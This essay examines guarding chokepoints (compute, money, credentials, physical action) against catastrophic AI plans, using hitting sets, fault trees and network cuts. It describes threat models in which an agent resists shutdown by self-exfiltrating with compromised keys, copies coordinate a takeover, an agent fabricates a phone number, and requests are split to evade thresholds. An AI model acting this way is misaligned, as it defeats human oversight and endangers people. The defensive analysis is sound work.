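# Guarding the chokepoints that every dangerous AI plan must pass through

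## The argument for guarding resources instead of foreseeing plans

Guarding chokepoints is a strategy in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Because people cannot list in advance every harmful plan that a very capable AI system might produce, supporters of this strategy would watch the things such a system must obtain before it can carry out any plan. These are chiefly computing power, money, credentials and the means to act in the physical world. Arms control works in a similar way, since governments track enriched uranium without needing to guess how a would-be bomb-maker intends to use it.

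The worry concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that can "autonomously act and pursue goals" (Russell, Kahneman and colleagues, 2023). Unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops, an agent receives a goal, breaks it into steps, operates software to carry them out and changes course when a step fails. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from a research project called CRUX, in which researchers told an agent to build an iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so for about $1,000, with a single human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its own work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten.

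Catastrophe here means irreversible harm on the scale of civilisation, with human extinction as the extreme case. A route is any sequence of actions that ends in catastrophe, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Researchers have described some routes, at least in part. Bollinger and colleagues sketch the opening of one: an agent inside an AI company faces an evaluation that may lead to its modification or shutdown, obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, copies itself to outside servers with compromised access keys, and pays for more servers in cryptocurrency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that few such step-by-step accounts exist and aims to supply more. Defenders can use these accounts to block the routes they describe, but the routes that no account describes remain a problem.

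### Why a list of forbidden plans fails

Defenders who ban each dangerous plan as they think of it can expect a problem called the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* defines it as the tendency of an AI under a new restriction to choose a strategy as close as possible to the banned one and perhaps just as dangerous. In the standard example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. Its designers discover that it would administer heroin, so they forbid heroin. The AI then finds another chemical or trick that does nearly the same thing.

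The essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which to expect an AI to replace a blocked plan with a similar one. First, the AI has to choose actions by their consequences, so that a similar plan still scores well when the original is blocked. Second, the domain has to be too rich for designers to check every alternative. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the centre square and check every other square to be certain that none amounts to the same move, but nobody can check every plan similar to a forbidden one in the real world. Third, the designers must lack an exact test for what they want to rule out. Chess programmers never have to patch their program's definition of winning because they have an exact test for victory, but "harmful" has no such definition. The essay finds the same pattern among people. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, the practice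 that replaces it often barely complies with the letter of the law.

The essay is about restrictions that developers write into an AI's own decision rule, but its reasoning also applies to defenders who ban plans from outside. These defenders may be worse off, because the AI chooses its plan after the bans are set and may have read them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers currently train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public debates about countering it, and compares this to handing an adversary one's war plans.

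Defenders should expect a better planner to find plans they missed, and chess shows why. Stockfish 17, a chess program, plays far better than any human. A person cannot predict its next move, since that would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has, but can be nearly certain that it will win. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI far beyond human ability, makes this comparison. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry, compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the odds an observer would give for Deep Blue's next move. The observer's forecast for any single turn is the same for both programs. But an unlikely move from Deep Blue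 should make its opponent expect to do worse, because Deep Blue has probably seen something, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make the opponent expect to win sooner. Defenders should likewise treat a surprise from a stronger planner as bad news, and any plan missing from their list would be a surprise.

In human chess, results are fairly predictable, but single moves are much harder to predict. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines positions with at least ten reasonable moves, in games between evenly matched players, and reports that a model picking the most likely move every time is right less than 18% of the time. In almost a quarter of those positions, the player chose a move outside the ten best.

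The planner also does not need many gaps in the list. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measures how much the player with the white pieces gains by secretly taking a few well-chosen moves from a chess program. One such move raises the average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.91. By analogy, defenders could block most of a planner's strong moves and still lose.

Chess may be a misleading comparison. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls it a poor model because battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to control, however clever. If so, the prediction that the stronger planner wins is less certain. That would not show that the list of chokepoints works, since a world too complex for the planner to control is presumably also too complex for the defenders to catalogue.

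Some things about the stronger player remain predictable. Adler's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains their distinction between easy calls, which concern endpoints, and hard calls, which concern the path. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without being able to follow its molecules. The case for guarding resources depends on another easy call, about what an agent will need along the way. Arbital's entry suggests this might be possible because observers can be surer of the means a capable agent will use than of its goals. Similarly, a chess spectator who can't predict any moves can still know that a player with only a king cannot give checkmate, however skilled that player is.

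### The four resources

A resource, in this argument, is something that an agent must have or use in order to act. There are four on the list.

- Compute is processing power, mostly specialised chips, on which AI systems train and run. An agent that copies itself needs a server for the copy.
- Money needs no definition. The agent in the App Store test spent about $1,000 of it.
- A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, such as a password or a verified account. The key to a company's cloud account is one, and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quotes a commentator who says that "we are all handing agents cloud credentials right now".
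- Physical action, or actuation in the technical literature, covers effects on the material world through machines, laboratories or people. A plant worker who mixes a batch of chemicals because an emailed order asked for it supplies physical action to whoever sent the email.

Bollinger and colleagues divide the resources differently, listing compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as what an escaped agent would accumulate. Labour and energy have no heading of their own among the four. An agent would have to buy them or get them through a credential or a person.

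### Five premises and a conclusion

A guard is a person, institution or program that can see a request for a resource and refuse it. A guard set is a group of resources such that every route needs at least one of them. The argument holds that the four resources form a guard set, and that guards can actually hold it:

1. Necessity: every catastrophic route needs at least one of the four resources.
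2. Narrowness: each resource comes through few points, and someone at those points can refuse it.
3. Distinguishability: the guards can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones.
4. Robustness: a capable agent cannot get the resource another way.
5. Persistence: all this stays true as AI spreads through the economy.

Conclusion: nobody needs to foresee the plans.

Let R be the set of all routes and G the set of four resources. The necessity premise is that every r in R needs at least one g in G. Because R includes routes that nobody has imagined, the premise covers more than any list of known routes, and defenders cannot establish it by checking the routes they know. They have to argue from what acting in the world requires in general. The premise also does not specify which resource a given route needs. One route may depend on chips and another on credentials alone, so guarding only chips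 would not block the second.

For the argument to work, a route must need more of some resource than the agent has at the start. An agent that is already running has some compute, and a guard can refuse only requests for more.

A chokepoint can be narrow without being robust. It is narrow if the regular supply of a resource passes through only a few suppliers. According to Bollinger and colleagues, there is an "inference chokepoint" of this kind (inference is the running of a trained model), because an agent at the frontier of ability must run its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers. A chokepoint is robust if it is also hard for an agent to get around those suppliers, whether by theft, borrowing an account, persuading an employee, using a substitute, or changing the plan to need less of the resource.

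Guards need distinguishability because refusing everyone would also stop honest customers from renting servers or opening accounts. They have to sort requests, often with little information. An order for servers looks much the same whether the servers will host an online shop or a copy of an escaped agent. In the App Store test, the agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers went through the logs. A guard would have to catch such a fabrication while the request is still pending.

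The first four premises could all be true this year and false in five years, so the argument also needs persistence, meaning that they stay true. A technical change and an economic change could each undermine them. The technical change is a fall in the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which this fall makes a control stop working. The economic change, called integration here, is the process by which AI agents receive resources and authority for ordinary work. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that an institution has put in charge of, say, military supply chains or an energy grid. Such an agent has access by design, so it doesn't need to acquire it.

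The conclusion follows from the five premises together. Any route, known or unknown, needs more of some listed resource. The agent must seek that resource at a guarded point, where the guard recognises the request and refuses it, and the agent has no way around the guard, now or later. The route therefore fails at that step, whatever its other steps are.

### Where the reasoning is already in use

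A proposal can use part of the argument without accepting all five premises, and several do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep reliable track of where they are, so that terrorists and hostile states cannot get hold of AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also makes compute the main point of intervention. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that cloud companies establish who their customers are. The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still recorded as not enacted in a copy from March 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really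 Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reports that his team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction, including control of key physical systems, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

Chip tracking and customer checks are mostly meant to stop human actors such as smugglers, rival states, and developers who break the rules. The argument for also using them against an AI agent that acts on its own depends on the five premises.

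If the argument is sound, guarding resources can stop even plans that defenders have not foreseen. A cloud company that turns away a customer it cannot identify blocks every plan that needed those servers, without having to learn what the customer intended. The protection also does not depend on deterrence, which works on an adversary that weighs consequences. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy. Refusing access works whether or not it deters the agent, provided that the refusal comes before the agent has its own supply of the resource.

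## What makes a resource a chokepoint

Refusing access stops an agent only if the agent needs the resource, can get it in few places, and meets someone there who can say no. A chokepoint is therefore a resource that passes three tests:

- It is necessary: every route needs it.
- It is narrow: the supply comes from few sources.
- It is guardable: someone can see a request for it and refuse.

Guarding a chokepoint requires the ability to watch what passes through it and the ability to block it, and a government may have one without the other. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit the hubs of global networks. It calls watching the traffic through a hub the "panopticon effect" and shutting an adversary out the "chokepoint effect". Farrell and Newman expected the United States, acting with its allies, to be able to do both through SWIFT, the messaging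 system that banks use for payments. They expected it to be able only to watch on the internet, because it had no domestic institution that could order companies to cut off other states. A hub that its guards can watch but cannot close fails the third test.

Any plan that relies on people needs oxygen, but oxygen is not a chokepoint because it is in the air everywhere and nobody can withhold it. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium pass all three tests for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs one or the other, few plants can make them, and governments can inspect those plants. But an engineered disease needs neither, so even these materials are not necessary to every dangerous plan.

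Electricity is harder to classify as a chokepoint. Every AI system needs it, and a utility can disconnect a customer. But utilities supply nearly every home and workshop, so an agent refused power at one address can use a socket at another. Meters measure how much power a customer uses but not what it is used for. Very large users have fewer options because they must arrange their supply with the utility in advance.

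### What a chokepoint is not

A bottleneck is whatever limits the speed of a plan, and it becomes a chokepoint only if someone can guard it. A chemical process that takes six weeks delays every plan that uses it, but the wait is not a chokepoint because nobody can stop the agent from waiting.

A warning sign alerts defenders to a problem but doesn't stop it. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing modelled a small computer network with an alarm system and used a program to find every way an intruder could take control of one machine. In some of these attacks, the alarm sounds but the intruder still succeeds. An alarm adds protection only if someone can act on it before the attack is over.

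A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown alone stops the whole system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a reactor that gets its water through one valve and two pumps. Either pump can do the job alone, but the reactor loses its water if the valve sticks shut, so the valve is the single point of failure. An adversary's plan can have one too, such as a forged document, but the adversary may be able to switch to a plan that doesn't need the document. A chokepoint has to be a single point of failure for every plan the adversary could use.

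People who study attacks often divide them into stages, such as getting in, gaining more authority and reaching the target. Blocking a stage stops only the attacks that include it. In the model network, the intruder could take four kinds of step, and every successful attack used the same three. Without the fourth, the intruder could still succeed but would set off the alarm. A stage is also something the attacker does, so there may be no supplier who could refuse to provide it.

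### Routes as sets

Few resources are necessary to every route, which is why the argument relies on a group of four. The formal version treats each route r as the set of resources that the agent must still obtain or use under a guard's eye. R is the set of all routes, as before. A set H of guarded resources is a guard set if

H ∩ r ≠ ∅ for every r in R,

which means that H shares at least one member with every route. Mathematicians call H a hitting set.

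Jha and colleagues found the same structure in computer security. They looked for the smallest group of attack steps whose removal leaves the intruder with no way to succeed, and proved that this problem is equivalent to finding a minimum hitting set. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast on every large case. They therefore offer a shortcut, which is to choose the step that appears in the most attacks, strike out those attacks, and repeat. With four resources no shortcut is needed because there are only 16 possible groups to try, so the hard part is knowing what belongs in R.

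If an agent already holds everything a route needs, and no guard checks how it uses what it holds, then r is the empty set for that route. No H can share a member with the empty set, so no choice of guards blocks the route. The necessity premise therefore amounts to the claim that R contains no empty route.

### A worked example

Let C stand for chips, M for money, K for credentials and A for physical action. Suppose defenders know of five routes: {C,M}, {K,A}, {M,A}, {C,K} and {M,K}. The routes are invented to illustrate the counting, but it is easy to imagine an example of each. In {C,M}, an agent pays to rent servers, and in {M,A} it pays people to do physical work.

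No single guard is enough. A guard on money misses {K,A} and {C,K}, a guard on credentials misses {C,M} and {M,A}, and a guard on chips or on physical action misses three routes. There are six ways to guard two resources:

| Guarded pair | Route the pair misses |
|---|---|
| C and M | {K,A} |
| C and K | {M,A} |
| C and A | {M,K} |
| M and A | {C,K} |
| K and A | {C,M} |
| M and K | none |

Money and credentials are the only pair that works, and defenders on a tight budget might reasonably stop there.

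The smallest guard sets change if there is also a route that nobody had listed, {A}, in which a company has put an agent in charge of its machines and the agent can cause the catastrophe by using them. The agent doesn't need to rent anything, pay anyone or log in anywhere new, so only a guard on physical action can stop it. That guard has to check the agent's commands to the machines, because the agent never asks for access. Three of the old routes are still unguarded: {C,M}, {C,K} and {M,K}. No single resource appears in all three, so defenders need two more guards. Two guards are therefore no longer enough, and the smallest guard sets are physical action plus any two of the other three resources.

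The defenders who chose money and credentials had correctly checked that the pair stopped all five routes they knew. But those five routes were no evidence about the sixth. Even five hundred known routes would not have been much better, because the routes people have thought of are not a fair sample of all possible routes.

The premise that every dangerous plan needs a given resource has to rest on a reason that applies to any plan, because a survey of known plans can't rule out an unstudied one that does without the resource. For example, software has to run on a processor, so any plan that involves running software needs one, including plans nobody has studied.

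Computer security has the same limit. The program that Jha and colleagues wrote finds every attack that their model of the network allows. When they added two more computers and four more kinds of attack step to the model, the program's map of possible attacks had 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. But a weakness that the analysts leave out of the model cannot appear on the map.

### The same idea in safety engineering

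Engineers arrived at hitting sets by studying how machines fail. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its water, and works back through the failures that could cause it. Vesely and colleagues define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of failures that together cause the event. In the reactor example, the minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. Vesely and colleagues also define a minimal path set as a smallest combination of failures whose absence guarantees that the event does not happen. The reactor has two: the valve and the first pump, and the valve and the second pump.

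If the unwanted event is a catastrophe and the basic events are the agent's successes in obtaining resources, the smallest routes are the minimal cut sets, and the smallest guard sets are the minimal path sets. The handbook's algebra turns one into the other. Write T for the catastrophe, a dot for "and", a plus for "or" and a prime for "not". The five original routes give

T = C·M + K·A + M·A + C·K + M·K.

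De Morgan's theorem converts the "not" of a whole expression into the "not" of its parts, swapping "and" with "or":

T′ = (C′ + M′)·(K′ + A′)·(M′ + A′)·(C′ + K′)·(M′ + K′).

Multiplying out and dropping the redundant terms leaves

T′ = M′·K′ + C′·M′·A′ + C′·K′·A′.

So defenders prevent the catastrophe if they deny money and credentials. They also prevent it if they deny physical action and chips together with either money or credentials. When the sixth route joins the list, A alone is sufficient for T, so {K,A} and {M,A} become redundant and the expression shrinks to

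T = A + C·M + C·K + M·K.

Every term of the new T′ contains A′ and two others, which matches the result of the previous count.

Another example in the handbook is closer to the reasoning behind chokepoints. A pump fills a pressure tank, a pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and a timer cuts the power after 60 seconds in case the switch fails. Vesely and colleagues find five minimal cut sets for a burst tank. Two are single failures, a relay that sticks and a fault in the tank itself. The other three are pairs of failures, and each pair includes the pressure switch. Vesely and colleagues object that the design monitors the controls when it should monitor the pressure, and suggest fitting a relief valve to the tank and removing the timer rather than strengthening the parts one by one.

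Guarding a necessary resource covers every plan that uses it, including plans nobody foresaw, but no plan that avoids it. Similarly, a relief valve releases excess pressure whatever the cause, including causes the engineers left out of their fault tree, but it can't stop a tank wall from cracking at normal pressure.

### The same idea in networks

Military planners worked on a version of the problem for railways in the 1950s. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) describes a secret 1955 report for the US Air Force by T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, a retired general. Harris and Ross modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as 44 districts joined by 105 links, and gave each link a capacity. They wanted to cut the network in two with the least effort.

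Harris and Ross criticised the usual method, in which specialists pictured a railway as a collection of through lines and planned to cut each one. Even if every line is cut, traffic may still get through by other routes. Suppose one line runs from the source S through town X to the destination D, another runs from S through town Y to D, and a branch line joins X and Y. If bombers destroy the track between S and X and the track between Y and D, both lines are broken, but a train can still go from S to Y, take the branch to X and continue to D. In the terms used here, the bombers blocked the plans on their list but missed a plan that used the remaining track.

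A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the source from the destination, so every path has to cross it, including paths nobody has listed. L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, took the railway problem from Harris and proved the central result about cuts. As *Operational Research* (2023) states it, the largest flow from source to destination equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. Their first version appeared in 1954 in RAND's series *Notes on Linear Programming*, and the journal version is *Maximal Flow Through a Network*.

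No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because everything that flows has to cross it. The harder half of the theorem is that some flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. As Schrijver points out, Harris and Ross's numbers fit the theorem. They found a way to move 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and a cut with a capacity of exactly 163,000 tons. Because the two are equal, no flow could be larger and no cut could have a smaller capacity. They labelled the cut "the bottleneck", and it was one for the Soviet railway, but it was not a chokepoint for the Americans, who could bomb the links but had no one there to inspect the trains and turn some of them back.

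A cut works without a list of every path, but it still depends on the map. If the planners leave a road or a canal off the map, freight can use it to get around the cut. Anyone who claims that the four resources form a guard set is also claiming that the map of what agents can act through is complete. This is a large claim, though smaller than claiming to have listed every plan.

Defenders often lack the means to close a whole cut. According to *Discounted Cuts* (2025), Wollmer studied which links to remove when a planner can remove only a fixed number, a problem now usually called network interdiction. In a much-studied form of the problem, named after Wood's paper *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), the defender uses a limited budget to destroy links, and the adversary then sends as much as possible through those that remain. Because the defender plans for the adversary's best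 possible reply, it does not have to guess which path the adversary prefers.

The best single firm to guard may lie outside the layer with the least total capacity. Suppose a good enters a country through three importers, with capacities of 10, 1 and 1 units, and then passes through two warehouses with capacities of 4 each. Any importer can deliver to either warehouse. The warehouses are the smallest cut, since together they can pass only 8 units and the importers can handle 12. But closing one warehouse still lets 4 units through, while closing the largest importer lets through only 2. A guard who can watch only one firm should therefore watch that importer, because one firm's share of the supply matters more here than the total capacity of its layer.

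Interdiction also has a different aim from the chokepoint argument. A railway that loses most of its capacity may no longer be able to supply an army, but an agent whose route needs one unit of the good in the example can still get it from the 2 units that remain.

### Gates and thresholds

A guard can set up a gate, which checks every use of a resource, or a quantity threshold, which triggers a check only when a customer asks for more than a set amount. A bank uses a gate when it asks for identification before opening any account. Guards like thresholds because they leave most honest customers alone and cause fewer false alarms.

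An agent can get around a threshold by splitting a large request into many small ones. Suppose cloud companies check only customers who rent more than 1,000 chips, and an agent wants 10,000. It can rent them as ten customers with 1,000 chips each, and none will be checked. In general, an agent that needs a quantity q can avoid a threshold t by making about q/t separate requests, and a guard who looks at requests one at a time won't notice.

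Guards can add up what each customer rents, and share records to get totals across suppliers. This is easier with three suppliers than with three hundred, so a narrow supply also makes a resource easier to guard. To stay under a threshold on chips, an agent must then pose as several unrelated customers, which takes several identities. The threshold therefore depends on a gate on credentials. If anyone can open accounts under invented names, the threshold gives little protection, and the guard on chips fails along with the guard on credentials, even if the two looked independent.

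Thresholds also require some of the foresight that the strategy was meant to make unnecessary. A gate works even if no one knows how much of the resource a dangerous plan would use. To set a threshold, however, defenders must claim that no catastrophic plan, known or unknown, can succeed with less. That claim can also become false, because the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall.

Whether a resource is a chokepoint can also depend on how much of it a plan needs. A small user can get electricity almost anywhere, but one that needs as much as a large factory cannot. Electricity can therefore be a chokepoint only for plans that need a lot of it.

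### Narrow for whom?

A supply is narrow for an agent only if the agent has no workable way to reach the same end without the guarded suppliers. A substitute may take money, time or a risk of exposure. If the agent can spend the money and time and accept the risk, the supply is not narrow for that agent, even if only one supplier serves the regular market.

A hub can be very hard to replace. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* explains that whoever builds a rival network has to persuade large numbers of users to move to a hub that at first connects them to hardly anyone. A small group cannot do that, but a large state may be able to try. A Lawfare article reports the political scientist Thomas Oatley's account of why American financial sanctions worked against terrorist organisations, and later helped bring Iran to negotiate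 over its nuclear programme, but have been less effective against Russia. The sanctions used the same central position in the financial network each time, but the targets differed in power.

A substitute may be easier or harder for an AI agent to use than for a human. An agent might easily write a large body of software that would be ruinously expensive for a smuggler to develop, but find it awkward to rent a warehouse in person, which a smuggler could do easily. Defenders therefore can't simply apply estimates of difficulty based on humans to AI agents.

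Three measures let us compare resources on narrowness and guardability, but necessity has no such measure because it depends on an argument about what routes require.

- The coverage count is the number of suppliers that guards would have to watch in order to cover 95% of the supply. A low number is good for defenders, but the last 5% still matters. If a route needs 1% of the supply, the unwatched part could meet that need five times over.
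- The substitute cost is what the cheapest way around those suppliers would cost the agent in question. It should include the option of redesigning the plan to use less of the resource.
- The detection time is how long it takes guards to notice that someone has diverted the resource to a forbidden use. It matters in comparison with the time the agent needs to finish. Guards who audit once a month may stop a plan that takes a year after the diversion, provided that they can still get the resource back or shut it off, but a plan that takes a week can be over before they look.

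## Whether every catastrophic route needs a scarce resource

The reasons for thinking that every route needs one of the four resources vary in strength. Lifting a piano to a fourth-floor flat always takes energy. In practice it also takes movers or a crane, because nobody has another way to do it, and in many cities it takes a permit to block the street. The movers could ignore the permit, and an engineer could one day invent a new kind of hoist, but the lift would still take energy.

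### Three grades of necessity

A resource can be necessary in three ways:

- Physical necessity means that no known physics allows a route to do without the resource.
- Technological necessity means that nobody has another way at present.
- Institutional necessity means that a law, a contract or a custom demands it.

A capable agent cannot change a physical requirement, but it could change a technological one by inventing something. It could get around an institutional requirement by breaking the rule or finding someone willing to waive it, and sometimes people will drop the rule unprompted. The need for each of the four resources is a mixture of these kinds of requirement.

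| Resource | What physics requires | What present technology requires | What institutions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Some device that computes, and energy to run it | Many specialised chips, for the most capable systems | An account with a cloud company, or a lawful purchase |
| Money | Nothing | Nothing | Payment for most goods and labour |
| Credentials | Nothing | A secret key, where sound encryption protects a system | Proof of identity or permission |
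| Physical action | Some material effect, if people are to die or things are to break | Human hands, for most varied work | Licences and approvals for dangerous materials and machines |

Money is the weakest of the four. A plan may need steel, but it needs money only because the steel's owner wants payment, and the owner might instead accept a promise or hand the steel over to someone with the authority to order it. Credentials are slightly stronger. Most systems require a password only because a designer chose to require one, but good encryption adds a technological barrier, since nobody knows a practical way to compute the key. That barrier protects only what is encrypted, and the software around it may have flaws.

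Compute and physical action are physically necessary, but only in a very loose sense. An AI must run on some kind of computer, and the world has billions of them. The need for thousands of advanced chips is technological, and better software could reduce it. Similarly, something material must reach the people a plan would harm, but the need for human hands to deliver it is technological, and RAND has warned that robotics and frontier AI are converging in ways that raise national-security risks.

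### The case for necessity

The best argument for the premise begins with what an AI system is. A program turns inputs into outputs, and its outputs harm nobody until they reach a machine or a person who acts on them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses this as a formula. An agent's effect on the world is the sum

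IKC + KC + C,

where I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. (The letters have different meanings here from those in the earlier example with chips and credentials.) Control is the set of actions that the agent can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. The first term covers what the agent discovers and then puts to use. The second covers what it does by following known procedures. The third covers what it does through authority alone, as when a leader of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it.

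Control appears in all three terms, so the sum equals C × (1 + K + IK). If control is zero, the effect is zero, however intelligent the agent is. With full knowledge (K = 1), raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the total by half, while doubling control doubles it. Luuk offers the formula as a schematic, so the exact numbers mean little.

This result follows from the formula's definitions, though. One of Luuk's axioms is that an agent has negligible effect if it cannot act on the world or communicate, so control includes the ability to send a message. Every route surely needs that ability, but nearly every AI system already has it, because a system that could not answer its users would be useless to them.

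*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Vermeer and colleagues, examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. It leaves aside whether an AI would try. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

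The team concluded that nuclear weapons did not meet its standard, because launching all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

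Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that the team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

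Heating came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought that people could survive ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, by moving to cooler places. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure how an AI would be instrumental in it.

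The team drew four requirements for extinction from these cases. The AI must have extinction as its objective. It must control key physical systems, such as chemical plants. It must be able to persuade or deceive people and to hide what it is doing. It must also be able to keep running without human maintainers.

Only two of these requirements, controlling physical systems and keeping machines running without people, involve something a guard could withhold. The first is physical action, and so is most of the second. An agent already has its objective and its skill at deception when it acts, so nobody can withhold them then. The study therefore supports guarding physical action but gives little direct support to guarding chips, money or credentials.

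The team derived the requirements from only three scenarios, but there is reason to expect that other scenarios would also require physical action. To kill everyone, something physical has to reach people all over the planet, including those in hiding. It is hard to see how even a plan that nobody has thought of could avoid this.

Catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, however, and its requirements are looser because some people may survive and keep maintaining the power stations. RAND found extinction implausible unless someone was seeking it, but a catastrophe may not need that objective. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an agent that causes one through competent action without necessarily intending it. A full nuclear exchange would not meet RAND's test for extinction, but it would still count as a catastrophe here if civilisation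 never recovered. As The Sociable reports, RAND acknowledges that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. RAND also notes that an adversary could combine methods, so a disease that spared more than 1% of people might be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived.

The nuclear finding also depends on how many weapons exist today. The Debrief quotes Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that today's weapons could probably not cause extinction but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might. The shortage of warheads reflects current technology and politics rather than a physical limit.

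### Winning without inventions

An agent might not need new weapons or superhuman intelligence to cause a catastrophe. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AI systems that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the essay estimates that the developer could reuse the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

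These copies could earn money and rent more hardware. They could recruit people, by threats or honest offers, to rent servers and buy property in their own names. With a fairly modest site that was safe from shutdown, the copies could develop weapons or equip robots until they were stronger than the world's armies. The essay compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

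The figures depend on a model of what the first human-level system would cost to train, and the essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies all work together against humanity. Even if we grant both, the story fits the necessity premise fairly well, because the copies keep needing servers, land, bank accounts and factories that belong to someone else. The exception is the first stage, when the hundreds of millions of copies run on hardware the developer already owns. No outside supplier would receive a request for that hardware, so only the developer could act as a guard.

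A longer list of methods gives a similar result. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might gain power by improving its own abilities, breaking into computers, making money, taking over automated factories or weapons, hiring or coercing people, developing technology, or threatening destruction. Each of these normally requires at least one of the four resources. The system might also hide its activities and coordinate with copies of itself, but these mostly support the other methods. Political influence is an exception, since a system that argues well needs little more than a way to reach an audience.

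Sceptics object that takeover stories leave out the practical obstacles. New weapons need materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. Adding researchers may not help much if science is short of data and instruments. Annual output of academic papers has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress. Leaders who commanded great loyalty usually earned it in person, which would be hard to do by text or video. If an agent relied on payment instead, a government could freeze its accounts.

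Some of these obstacles, such as the need for a factory, are chokepoints, but the fifteen-year wait is only a bottleneck. Copies of an AI system might shorten it, since they could think and share results much faster than human laboratories. Delays in developing new weapons also do not protect anyone from an agent that uses existing ones.

How long a technological requirement would hold against a very intelligent agent depends on how much of the work is thinking. Luuk explored this with a simulation in which an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, many of which lead nowhere. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of a productive pick is

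π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk uses β as the measure of intelligence. An agent with β = 0.9 has the largest advantage over an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 when almost every hypothesis is a dead end. As r, the share of hypotheses that are productive, approaches zero, the first agent's rate of progress approaches a maximum of nine times the second's. When one hypothesis in ten is productive, the ratio is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8.

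In the model, testing a hypothesis takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Luuk made tests in the physical world 100 times as slow as tests in software. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis then needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in software. So a technological requirement could hold for a long time if getting around it takes slow experiments. Luuk's real-world example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

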